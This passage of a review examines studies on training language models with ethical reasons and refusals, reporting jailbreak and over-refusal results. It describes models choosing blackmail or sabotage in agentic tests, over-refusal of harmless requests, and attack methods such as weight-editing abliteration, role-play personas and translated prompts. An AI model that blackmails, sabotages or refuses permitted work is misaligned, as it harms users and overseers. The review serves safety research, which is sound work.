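Next, the researchers generated new answers with instructions added to the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before a conversation. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the training data contained the original scenarios followed by answers with more ethical reasoning. Training on this data lowered the rate to about 3%. They repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results,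 so the number of examples does not explain the gap. Expanding the better set to 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of adding reasons. However, the first set contained some ethical reasoning too. In one published transcript from that set, the assistant rejects sabotage because it would compromise its integrity. The added instructions also encouraged openness and deference to humans, so the assistant's attitude may have differed between the sets, as well as how much it explained.

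In the most efficient data set, users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, rather than the model facing one itself. The users could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let software take larger defensive actions without human approval, and asks where to set the limit. Claude declines to pick a number, asks why an earlier automatic response caused a blackout, and suggests automating only small, reversible measures. The data set trains the model to give helpful answers like this one instead of refusing.

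Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as the 85-million-token set. The resulting model also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The wider range matters because training on the test scenarios can improve the test score without improving behaviour much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

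Claude wrote the advice data using Anthropic's constitution, whereas some other research used constitutions derived from a particular ethical theory. It drafted a scenario, improved the user's message, answered it with instructions to follow the constitution, and then rewrote the answer while consulting the relevant section. Skipping the final rewrite left the misbehaviour rate at 19%, almost as high as before training, while skipping the improvement of the user's message gave a rate of 2%, within the margin of error of the full procedure's result.

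Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can be more effective than only showing it good behaviour. The rewriting result could also have a broader explanation, because rewriting an answer can improve its recommendation, tone and detail as well as its reasons. The experiment does not show which of these mattered.

None of these results measures resistance to jailbreaks. In the agentic tests, nobody asks the model to cause harm, and it chooses harm as a way to reach a goal. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem such as weakness to a specific jailbreak. They object to it for agentic misbehaviour because they see the tests as samples of a much broader failure. Their advice therefore applies to known jailbreaks, and leaves open whether ethical reasons would help against new ones.

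### Assessing the request before answering

*Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering this question. The researchers started with 4,994 short harmful requests and used GPT-4o-mini to write versions disguised with slang, dialect, role-play or persuasion. For harmful requests, each training answer summarises what the user wants, states whether the request falls into a prohibited category and why, and then refuses. The researchers also included ordinary questions, whose answers begin with the same kind of assessment and continue with the model's original reply.

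They fine-tuned two chat models with LoRA and tested them on 26 attacks. To find out which parts of the training mattered, they also trained versions without the assessments and versions without the disguised requests. The averages below weight all 26 attacks equally.

| Training | Mistral 7B: average ASR | Llama 3.1 8B: average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.0% | 12.2% |
| Disguised requests, refusals without an assessment | 8.0% | 4.1% |
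| Undisguised requests, refusals after an assessment | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Disguised requests, refusals after an assessment | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The untrained models' results on three of the attacks come from an earlier paper, so the first row is less comparable with the other rows. The main comparison, between the second and fourth rows, does not use those results.

Training on plain refusals brought most of the benefit, and adding a moral assessment stopped most of the attacks that still succeeded. The assessment helped more against some attacks than others. For Llama, almost half of the added benefit came from requests translated into Malayalam and Tamil, where the attack success rate fell from 25% to 3% and from 23% to 2%, respectively. For Mistral, the largest gain was against strings of characters found by computer search, where the rate fell from 88% to 38%. Against role-play and most kinds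 of persuasion, the models trained on plain refusals already had rates of 2% or below, so an assessment could add very little.

Adding the assessment did not reduce accuracy further. With or without it, Mistral solved 47% of the problems in a school mathematics test, down from 50% before training, and Llama solved 85%, down from 86%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the versions with and without the assessment scored within a point of each other. It is uncertain how much either lost compared with the original Llama, because one table in the paper shows a fall from 69.7% to 67.2% and another shows a fall from 73% to 66%. The assessment does make the model slower, because the model has to write one even before answering a harmless question.

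The main experiments do not measure over-refusal, even though it can produce a low ASR. When Yang and colleagues removed the ordinary questions from the training data, the ASR fell to zero on nearly every attack, but accuracy also fell to zero on both ability tests, apparently because the model had learned to refuse everything.

Prompting gives some of the benefit without any training. The researchers added an instruction to the user's message asking the original models to check the request for harm. They tried three such instructions on 23 attacks, and the most conversational one lowered the average ASR to 3.9% for Mistral and 2.9% for Llama. Fine-tuning on refusals without an assessment lowered it to 4.5% for Mistral and 4.6% for Llama on the same attacks. Fine-tuning with the assessment did better than any of the instructions, at about 0.5% for both models.

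The reasons in this study are hardly moral. The model matches a request to one of eight categories based on OpenAI's usage policy, such as harassment or privacy violations, and explains the match. A model could do this well without considering who would be hurt or why that would be wrong. The results support teaching a model to examine a request before it answers, which may help simply because the decision to refuse no longer depends on the first few words of the answer.

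In the STAR-1 experiments, by contrast, ordinary chat models did slightly better when trained without the reasoning. Mistral and Llama are also ordinary chat models, so the results conflict. Yang and colleagues used a short, fixed template, which may explain the difference if such models learn it more easily than a long chain of thought.

### Refusals with an ethical explanation

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, used more clearly ethical reasons. For each of 4,289 harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. For example, the answer to a question about faking email addresses to deceive people describes this kind of fraud, declines to give techniques, and explains that the fraud can lead to identity theft and financial loss. The researchers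 added 5,711 ordinary examples, for a total of 10,000.

Abu Shairah and colleagues tested the trained models against abliteration, an attack that edits a model's weights to suppress refusals. The attacker needs a copy of the model but no disguised prompt. The attack works because refusal in many chat models depends heavily on a single pattern in the hidden states. The researchers suspected that short, formulaic refusals create this weakness and that longer, more varied ones would spread refusal more widely through the network.

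| Model | Original model: refusals before → after attack | With extended refusals: before → after attack | MMLU accuracy: original → with extended refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% | 47.5% → 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% | 65.6% → 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% | 60.9% → 59.6% |

The protection is strong and the loss of accuracy is small. The attack also did more damage to the models with extended refusals, which still mostly refused afterward. In Llama 2, for example, it lowered MMLU accuracy from 46.4% to 41.8% and made about one answer in nine incoherent.

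The comparison does not isolate the effect of the ethical explanation, though, because the baseline is the original chat model rather than one fine-tuned on the same 4,289 prompts with short refusals. The gain could come from the additional training, the length of the answers, or the neutral overview, which makes the start of a refusal look like the start of an ordinary answer.

The researchers' explanation of why the method works is also incomplete. They measured the distance between harmful and harmless prompts in the hidden states, and found that the attack reduced it less in the models with extended refusals. But after the attack, the distance was greater in the original Llama 2 (83.3) than in its extended-refusal version (61.0), even though the original refused far less. Distance alone therefore cannot explain the difference in refusals.

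Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test jailbreak prompts or over-refusal. They warn that their models might still be vulnerable to sophisticated manipulation of the context, and that users may find the longer refusals tiresome.

### Moral choices in games

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, report evidence on whether a model can learn to resist jailbreaks from moral examples that contain no harmful requests. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on games, one to be selfish and one to be partly moral, with 400 examples each.

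The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before responding. Both players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. The selfish agent maximises its own expected points. The moral agent also considers what would happen if the other player followed the same strategy, an idea taken from Kant's ethics. It chooses the strategy $x$ with the highest value of

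$$u(x) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi_{\text{average}}(x) + \kappa\,\pi_{\text{same}}(x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{average}}$ is the expected number of points against a typical human player, $\pi_{\text{same}}$ is the expected number if both players use $x$, and $\kappa$ is the weight on the moral part. Lu and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.5 and took the behaviour of a typical player from an earlier experiment with people.

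One of their examples gives each player 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 34. The selfish agent cooperates when it moves first but always defects when it moves second. This strategy earns about 51 points on average against a typical person, and would earn an average of 62 if both players used it, because one would get 34 and the other 90. An agent that instead repays cooperation with cooperation earns slightly less against a typical person, about 50 points, but 81 if both players do the same. The moral agent gives equal weight to these two situations, so it values the selfish strategy at about 57 and repaying cooperation at about 65, and chooses to repay cooperation.

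The researchers generated the games by choosing payoffs at random and calculating the best strategy. They selected 320 of the 400 examples so that the target agent's best strategy differed from that of other types, such as a pure altruist, and drew the other 80 at random. The training answers contain a step-by-step calculation and an explanation of the choice, but no refusals.

On 100 StrongREJECT prompts, the fine-tuned model scored 0.84, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o. The score measures how safe a model's answers are under the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each prompt, so higher is better. Lu and colleagues also tested for over-refusal with XSTest, where the fine-tuned model fully answered 96% of the prompts, compared with 92% for GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting. Accuracy on short factual questions was 37%, against 36%.

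There are several reasons to doubt the finding that fine-tuning on 400 games made GPT-4o far harder to jailbreak with no measured downside. It would be surprising if true, because Yong and Bach found that training on mathematics and code could remove a model's refusals.

The most important limitation is the missing comparison between the moral and selfish agents. Lu and colleagues report a single score, 0.84, for "the fine-tuned model" without saying which agent it was. If both agents scored 0.84, the cause would have to be something they share, such as step-by-step reasoning, rather than morality.

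The source of the baseline is also unclear. The researchers ran the fine-tuned model themselves, following a published protocol, but they do not say whether they ran GPT-4o and the rival models or took those scores from earlier publications. If they took the scores from earlier publications, the prompts, jailbreaks or judge may have differed, and 0.22 and 0.84 would not be a proper before-and-after comparison.

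Lu and colleagues also say they tested over-refusal on 500 harmless XSTest prompts, but XSTest contains only 250. Either they used some prompts more than once or the description is wrong. The experiment is weak evidence that moral choices protect against jailbreaks until someone repeats it with both agents and the original GPT-4o side by side.

### Where moral training and reasoning still fail

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) included some of the controls that the GPT-4o study lacks, but used reinforcement learning instead of SFT. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Singh's models also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some received rewards for moral actions and others for moral reasoning, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded.

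The test put the models in short stories, each with four possible actions. In one, a family cannot pay for a sick child's medicine, while a wealthy customer waits. Before each story, Singh added a persona meant to override the model's ethics, such as a hard-headed pragmatist, an eminent scientist or a scheming fictional character. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the choices were less ethical. The table shows results for Gemma 2 27B on 205 stories, averaged over five runs.

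| Training | Score without a persona | Average rise under five personas | Score as a named fictional character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.280 |
| Random rewards | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.282 |
| Rewards for moral actions | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| Rewards for moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.167 |

Personas appeared in a quarter of the training games for every trained model in the table. This exposure was not enough by itself, since the model trained with random rewards did no better than the untrained one. Training with moral rewards removed most of the personas' effect.

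Rewarding reasoning worked somewhat better than rewarding actions here, but not consistently. In an earlier comparison on 30 stories, without personas in training, the 27-billion-parameter model's average rise was 0.031 when reasoning was rewarded and 0.032 when actions were. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, rewarding actions did slightly better, though the uncertainty was large. These results support teaching reasons much less strongly than Anthropic's SFT results do.

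Named fictional characters remained the main weakness. Training had included only a generic fictional role, which the 27-billion-parameter model learned to resist almost completely, but a named character still raised its score from 0.045 to 0.167. The 9-billion-parameter model, trained without personas, had no protection against named characters. It scored 0.288 after training on moral reasoning and 0.246 without that training.

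Training the 27-billion-parameter model to act morally in a game also lowered its accuracy on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, from 78% to 66.5%. Singh checked that the model still gave readable answers, so the drop reflects changed judgements.

Chua, Thai and colleagues found in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that ethical framing can itself mislead a model into treating harmful help as the lesser evil. They then proposed a defence called ERR.

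Reasoning about a written policy has limits too. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after STAR-1 training. The model gave no unsafe answers when the harmful aim appeared directly in the text, but 45% of its answers were unsafe when it had to infer the aim from scattered pieces. It also refused 36.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which merely sound dangerous, compared with 1.6% before the training. With SafePath, another safety-training method for reasoning models, 18% of answers were unsafe when the aim was scattered, and refusals of harmless prompts rose to 41.2%.

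### What has been tested against jailbreaks

The experiments differ in what they tested and in whether they included a comparison that could isolate the effect of reasons.

| Study | Tested on | Comparison without the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 26 jailbreaks | Same prompts, refusals without an assessment |
| Lu and colleagues | Jailbreaks of 100 prompts | None; no separate score for the selfish agent |
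| Abu Shairah and colleagues | Editing of the model's weights | None; only the original chat model |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Agentic dilemmas | Good behaviour with less ethical reasoning |
| Singh | Moral choices under hostile personas | Rewards for actions, and random rewards |

Singh's personas resemble those in many jailbreaks, but the models had to choose between actions in a story, not respond to requests for dangerous information. A model that chooses the kind action while playing a villain might still explain how to make a weapon if asked.

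The evidence on jailbreaks therefore favours assessing a request before answering, while the best evidence for ethical reasons comes from agentic dilemmas. A direct test would fine-tune three copies of one model on the same harmful prompts, one with bare refusals, one with refusals that cite a rule, and one with refusals that give an ethical reason. The refusals citing a rule and those giving an ethical reason would need to be equally long and put the reason in the same place. Testing all three copies on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that resemble them would show whether the moral content itself adds protection and whether it changes how often the model refuses harmless requests.

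## Does the protection reach harms and attacks left out of training?

Training a model to refuse one kind of harm also makes it refuse others. In one experiment, models trained to refuse only harassment gave harmful answers to between 32% and 44% of plain requests about chemical and biological harms, down from 98% before training. Protection against new forms of attack is less dependable, because some attacks almost stop working after training while others keep succeeding. In both cases, a lower attack success rate (ASR) could also mean that the model now refuses more of everything, and few studies include the harmless prompts needed to check.

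A test prompt can involve a new harm, a new attack, or both. If the training examples refuse plain questions about breaking into a neighbour's house, a plain question about forging a prescription is a new harm, while a question about the same break-in, buried in a long role-play, is a new attack. To refuse both, the model needs a broader idea of what is harmful and the ability to recognise a familiar harm inside a role-play. Many real jailbreaks combine a new harm with a new attack.

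### Training on a single kind of harm

Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, looked for the opposite effect. They fine-tuned a pretrained Mistral 7B on ordinary instructions to get a helpful-only model, which gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 HarmBench behaviours, excluding the copyright category.

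They then wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. The consequentialist constitution requires the assistant to judge actions by their outcomes. The deontological one, based on Kant, forbids certain acts whatever the outcome. The virtuous one adapts Aristotle's ethics and requires the assistant to use its own judgement about every instruction. The subordinate one adapts Aristotle's description of a natural slave and requires the assistant to leave all ultimate goals to humans.

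The helpful-only model drafted the training answers, and a much larger model, Hermes 3 405B, revised them to fit one of the constitutions. In the paper's worked example, a user asks for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, and all four constitutions lead to a refusal. The consequentialist refusal is based on the pain and mistrust this would cause, and the deontological one on the co-worker's dignity and rights.

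Each data set had 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for the broad models, and only harassment or only illegal acts for the narrow ones. Combining these three choices of safety examples with four constitutions gave twelve models.

Some harassing requests also involve other harms, so Del Pinal and colleagues used two AI judges to screen the narrow sets. The judges checked 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content and flagged two, which the researchers removed. The judges also checked 700 prompts about illegal acts for misinformation and flagged none. They screened each set for only one other category, so only two tests of a new harm are clean: chemical and biological requests for the harassment models, and misinformation for the illegal-acts models. The table shows the share of harmful answers in those two tests.

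| Constitution | Chemical and biological: broad training | Chemical and biological: harassment only | Misinformation: broad training | Misinformation: illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 8.6% | 44.3% | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Deontological | 7.6% | 36.7% | 3.0% | 15.2% |
| Consequentialist | 13.8% | 31.9% | 5.2% | 24.4% |
| Subordinate | 10.5% | 44.3% | 24.1% | 28.9% |

Without any safety training, the rates of harmful answers were 97.6% for chemical and biological requests and 90.7% for misinformation. Averaged over the four constitutions, training only on harassment achieved about two thirds of the reduction that broad training achieved on chemical and biological requests, and training only on illegal acts achieved about 86% of the reduction on misinformation. Most of the protection therefore spread to the new harm, but leaving a category out still weakened it. The harassment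 models gave about four times as many harmful answers to chemical and biological requests as the broad models did.

Across all 240 behaviours, the least safe narrow model was the subordinate model trained on harassment. It gave harmful answers 35.8% of the time, about 56 percentage points less than the helpful-only model.

The illegal-acts models did even better on chemical and biological requests, answering only 5% to 14% of them harmfully. Three of the four beat the broad model trained on the same constitution. These results are weaker evidence of generalisation because nobody had screened the illegal-acts prompts for drugs or weapons.

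Protection was weaker for harms that had less in common with the training examples. The virtuous model trained on harassment gave harmful answers to 1% of harassment requests, 9% of misinformation requests, 37% of cybercrime requests and 44% of chemical and biological ones. Spreading lies about someone is a common form of harassment, which may be why the protection extended better to misinformation than to the other two categories.

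### Whether the choice of constitution matters

Del Pinal and colleagues tested whether the constitution that works best on harms covered in training also works best on harms left out. After broad training, the virtuous model was the safest overall, with 4.4% harmful answers. The deontological model had 6.3% and the consequentialist 7.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the subordinate model had 15.8%. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was the safest at 18.5%, followed by the virtuous at 22.0%, the deontological at 22.8% and the subordinate at 35.8%. After training on illegal acts alone, the virtuous model was again the safest at 9.5%, and the consequentialist was third at 13.3%.

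The clean tests show similar changes. After broad training, the virtuous, deontological and consequentialist models were about equally good at refusing misinformation requests. When misinformation was left out of training, the consequentialist model gave harmful answers to 24.4% of these requests, well above the other two. On chemical and biological requests, its rate of harmful answers was the highest after broad training but the lowest after training on harassment.

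The researchers conclude that developers should test how well a constitution carries over to new situations, as well as how safe it makes a model on familiar ones. This is sensible, but the significance tests overstate how certain the rankings are. They treat five answers to the same prompt as five independent results, so 42 chemical and biological prompts count as 210. The gap between 31.9% and 44.3% amounts to about five prompts. Each model was also trained only once, and retraining on the same data might change the order. The evidence that the subordinate constitution does poorly is more convincing, since it came last overall under all three kinds of training.

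The paper explains the spread of refusals with the persona selection hypothesis. On this view, a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning brings one of them out. A few hundred refusals of harassment could then bring out a character who also objects to poison. To test this, the researchers asked each model whether it agreed with 360 statements about ethics, none of which resembled the training prompts. The helpful-only model agreed with 63% of the deontological statements. The deontological models agreed with 96% when trained on harassment and 94% when trained on illegal acts. The consequentialist models agreed with 32% and 56%, respectively.

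The models had evidently learned more than a habit of refusing. But the experiment does not show a link between agreeing with statements about duty and refusing to help with a weapon. It also does not include a model trained on bare refusals of the same prompts. If such a model had refused as many requests about chemical and biological harms, the ethical character would have added nothing to safety.

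The experiment also provides little evidence about jailbreaks. The researchers describe no attack method, so the models apparently received the HarmBench behaviours as plain requests. One prompt in their chemical and biological test is a direct question about where to buy party drugs. The results show that refusals of plain requests extend to new harms, but not whether the models would still refuse if the requests were disguised.

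### An early attempt to defend one narrow domain

An experiment from December 2024 shows what can happen when training covers the harm but not the attack. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from giving any useful help with making a bomb, which they expected to be easier than blocking every kind of harm. One of their defences used SFT to train GPT-3.5 to refuse 3,725 HarmBench attacks, which covered bomb-making and many other harms. They mixed in harmless requests to preserve the model's usefulness, and trained three versions with different shares of attacks in the mix.

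Human judges read the answers and counted an attack as successful only if the answer added specific technical information that would help a novice build a lethal device. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Published jailbreaks | Automated rewriting | Hand-written informational framing | Strings found by computer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before training | 4.4% | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
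| 11% attacks in the mix | 0% | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| 15% attacks in the mix | 0% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 16% attacks in the mix | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Training stopped the published jailbreaks and the automated rewriting attack. Wang, Hughes and colleagues were not surprised, because the rewriting attack produces prompts much like those in the training data. The hand-written prompt, which had a different form, still worked at least some of the time on all three versions, and the computer search defeated two of them.

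Increasing the share of attacks in the training data helped the model resist the computer search, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The hand-written prompt succeeded more often on the versions trained with more attacks. Those success rates seem to be based on only ten answers per model, so the increase could be chance. Still, the version most inclined to refuse was no more resistant to that prompt. Even for a single subject, training on thousands of attacks did not stop a person from writing a prompt that worked.

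The researchers later built a separate classifier to check the conversation. It did better than the other defences, but an existing jailbreak could exploit a weakness in it.

### Keeping both topics and attacks out of training

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They took 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public collections, sorted them by topic, and combined them with 20 attack styles to build Egida, a data set of 61,830 prompts. They trained models on some topics and attack styles and tested them on others. The training topics included violent crime, cybercrime and hate, while the test topics were illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crime, and health. The test attacks included some of the styles that had worked best on the original models, which the researchers chose for that reason.

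The training and test sets overlap in places. Variants of one rewriting method appear in both, and so do closely related subjects, such as bioterrorism in training and biological weapons in testing. Even so, few experiments separate training from testing by both attack method and harm topic.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) was used to train each model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The rejected answers in Egida were harmful answers that the model being trained had given, and the preferred ones were safe answers from other models. Each model therefore trained only on prompts that had already drawn harmful answers from it.

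Training on all the examples available for each model, between 2,153 and 6,410, reduced attack success rates by 10% to 30% on new topics and new attack styles. Most of that reduction came from the first 2,000 examples, except in the smaller Qwen model, which improved steadily with more data. The most successful attack style still worked about 5% of the time. The largest training runs cost around $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones.

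Model family affected safety more than model size did. Before the training, larger models were safer, but after 1,000 training examples, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen 2.5 72B. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues could not find an explanation in the developers' technical reports. A protection rate measured on one family is therefore a poor guide to how well the same examples will protect another.

They also varied the number of topics and attack styles in training. More topics or styles helped in some cases but did not significantly lower the attack success rate overall, whereas more examples did. This may be because a model can learn something common to many attacks from only a few styles, or because the model became more reluctant to answer anything.

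Egida's results are encouraging for small safety sets, but they come from DPO and don't show how well SFT would work. DPO trains the model to prefer the refusal over the harmful answer it would have given, so it can correct that model's particular mistakes, whereas SFT makes such answers less likely only as a side effect. A fair comparison would train a second copy of the model by SFT on the same prompts and preferred answers, without the rejected ones. Some evidence suggests that SFT also protects against new attacks. Training on Yong and Bach's 50 plain examples reduced the success rate of attacks that weren't in those examples, though the reduction was smallest on WildJailbreak.

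### Refusal training that made models less safe

Training on safe answers can also fail outright. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's o1-mini to answer about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, then fine-tuned three chat models on the answers with LoRA. They tested the models on a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, six of which were absent from the training data.

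All three models gave harmful answers more often than before. The rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3 with 8 billion, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama 3 with 8 billion. When the researchers repeated the training, the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted, but the increase for Llama could have been due to chance.

The damage was not caused by languages being absent from the training data. Llama improved by two to three points in three such languages (Italian, Swahili and Javanese) and by a similar amount in Chinese, which was in the data.

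The content of the answers is a better explanation. An AI judge classified 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which handle a sensitive subject carefully without crossing into harm. Removing the boundary answers reduced the damage or reversed it, depending on the model. A small model may learn from such answers to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where to stop. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also suspect that the narrow new training erased some of the models' earlier safety training.

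This result is a particular concern for moral SFT because its answers often discuss the subject before declining or suggest an alternative, so they resemble boundary answers more than short refusals do. The result also shows that refusal data do not always make a model more cautious.

### How refusal spreads from the training prompts

Prompts can be more or less similar to the training examples, so measuring how refusal changes with distance from those examples would be more informative than labelling prompts "new" or "familiar". Wang (2026) designed an experiment to do this in *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*. The experiment fine-tunes three chat models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on small selections from WildJailbreak. Wang chose 47 prompts that have many close neighbours in the collection and 2,999 test prompts at varied distances.

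Wang measures the distance between prompts using the model's own embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt inside the network, after reducing them to fewer dimensions. Prompts that the model represents similarly therefore count as close, even if they share few words. The aim is to find out whether refusal training makes the model robust in general or protects it only against prompts close to the training examples. The same measurement on harmless prompts would show how far unwanted refusals spread.

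Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide figures for harmless prompts in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They took the harmful prompts from a safety training set and had GPT-4o remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless prompt three more times, moving further from the original each time. The last version of the filing cabinet prompt was only a request for how to obtain documents safely from an office.

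The fine-tuned model started as an uncensored version of Llama 3, which refused very little. The table shows how often it refused the harmless prompts. In the mixed training, ordinary examples had 80% of the weight and refusals 20%.

| Harmless prompt | Before training | After mixed training | After training on refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
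| One detail may be dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Several details may be dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

Refusals declined slowly as the prompts became less like the training examples. After mixed training, the model still refused almost half of the least similar versions. Xue and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to associate refusal with harmless parts of the training prompts, such as opening a cabinet or asking for steps, which they call refusal triggers. In the hidden states of a Llama 2 model trained by a related method, the ordinary requests that the model refused were also closer to the triggers than the ones it answered.

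*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how protection can spread to prompts left out of training. When a model trains on a prompt $x$, its answers to another prompt $x'$ change by an amount that depends on $K^t(x',x)$, which measures how similarly the model treats the two prompts at training step $t$. This value is high between toxic prompts, so learning to refuse one makes the model more likely to refuse others. But it is also high between toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound toxic, and it stays high throughout SFT.

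The same process thus produces both the protection against new harms and the unwanted refusals. The probability of refusing even ordinary prompts temporarily rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

### Better judgement or more caution?

When a model starts refusing an unfamiliar kind of attack, the attack success rate (ASR) falls whether the model has become better at recognising harm or only more reluctant to answer anything.

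Psychologists have a method for separating the two, called signal detection theory. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let $H$ be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

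The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher $d'$ means the model is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A lower $c$ means it refuses more readily in general.

For example, a model that refuses 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of about 2 and a $c$ of 0. If training raises those rates to 98% and 50%, $d'$ is still about 2, but $c$ falls to about −1. The model is no better at recognising harm, even though the share of harmful prompts it answers drops from 16% to 2%.

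Gupta and Tanwisuth used these measures to study system prompts in 13 models. Instructions that stressed refusal gave an average $c$ of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for instructions that stressed answering, and every model moved in the same direction. The instructions had a smaller and less consistent effect on $d'$. A system prompt can therefore make a model more likely to refuse without making it much better at distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test fine-tuning, which changes the model itself and could have a different effect.

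The experiments by Xue and colleagues allow the same calculation for SFT. One of their tests, JailbreakBench, contains 100 harmful requests and a matching set of harmless ones. None of these were in the training data. The refusal rates below are for the uncensored Llama 3. The values of $d'$ and $c$ come from the formulas, after a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each refusal count and 1 to each total.

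| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| Refusals and about 22,000 ordinary instructions | 100% | 96% | 0.88 | −2.14 |
| Refusals and 248 harmless versions of the harmful prompts | 97% | 56% | 1.67 | −0.98 |

Training with ordinary instructions cut the ASR from 80% to zero on JailbreakBench and from about 85% to 1.4% or less on two other collections. But the model also refused nearly all of the matching harmless requests, 96% of school mathematics problems and 99% of requests about database queries. The large fall in $c$ reflects how much more readily it refused. The small rise in $d'$ depends on only four harmless requests that it still answered, so it could be chance.

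Training with the 248 harmless versions produced a clearer improvement in $d'$, so SFT can teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless requests. All these rates come from searching for stock refusal phrases, though errors from that method are unlikely to explain a change from 10% to 96%.

General caution is therefore a serious alternative explanation for any result based only on harmful prompts, including those of Del Pinal and colleagues, who did not test over-refusal. The 500 helpful examples in each of their training sets may have limited over-refusal, but 22,000 ordinary instructions did not prevent it in the uncensored Llama.

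The results show that caution did not rise equally across all subjects. The virtuous model trained on harassment refused almost all harassment requests but little more than half of the chemical and biological ones. However, the same pattern would appear if the model had become wary of anything that sounds like its training prompts, including harmless questions.

The only harmless prompts in that study are the 360 statements about ethics. The broad subordinate model avoided a clear answer to 58% to 73% of them, depending on the category, compared with 11% or less for the helpful-only model. Despite this evasiveness, it was the least safe of the four broad models.

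Egida provides better evidence that general caution does not explain the protection. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used OR-Bench to measure how often models refused harmless prompts. In three of the four models, refusal rates stayed fairly stable while the attack success rate fell, as would be expected if the models had become better at recognising attacks. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's refusal rate rose to more than 20% after close to 4,000 examples. It was also the safest of the four, so caution probably accounts for part of its protection. When they trained the smaller Llama on an expanded set of 50,000 examples, it refused up to 35% of the main OR-Bench set and 70% of the hardest prompts.

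OR-Bench's prompts are plain requests, while the attacks in Egida use elaborate formats, so neither test measures whether a model will answer a harmless request in an elaborate format. A model could learn to refuse almost anything that looks like a jailbreak, as some of those trained by Gupta, Shah and Zhang did, and still do well on both tests as long as it answered plain questions.

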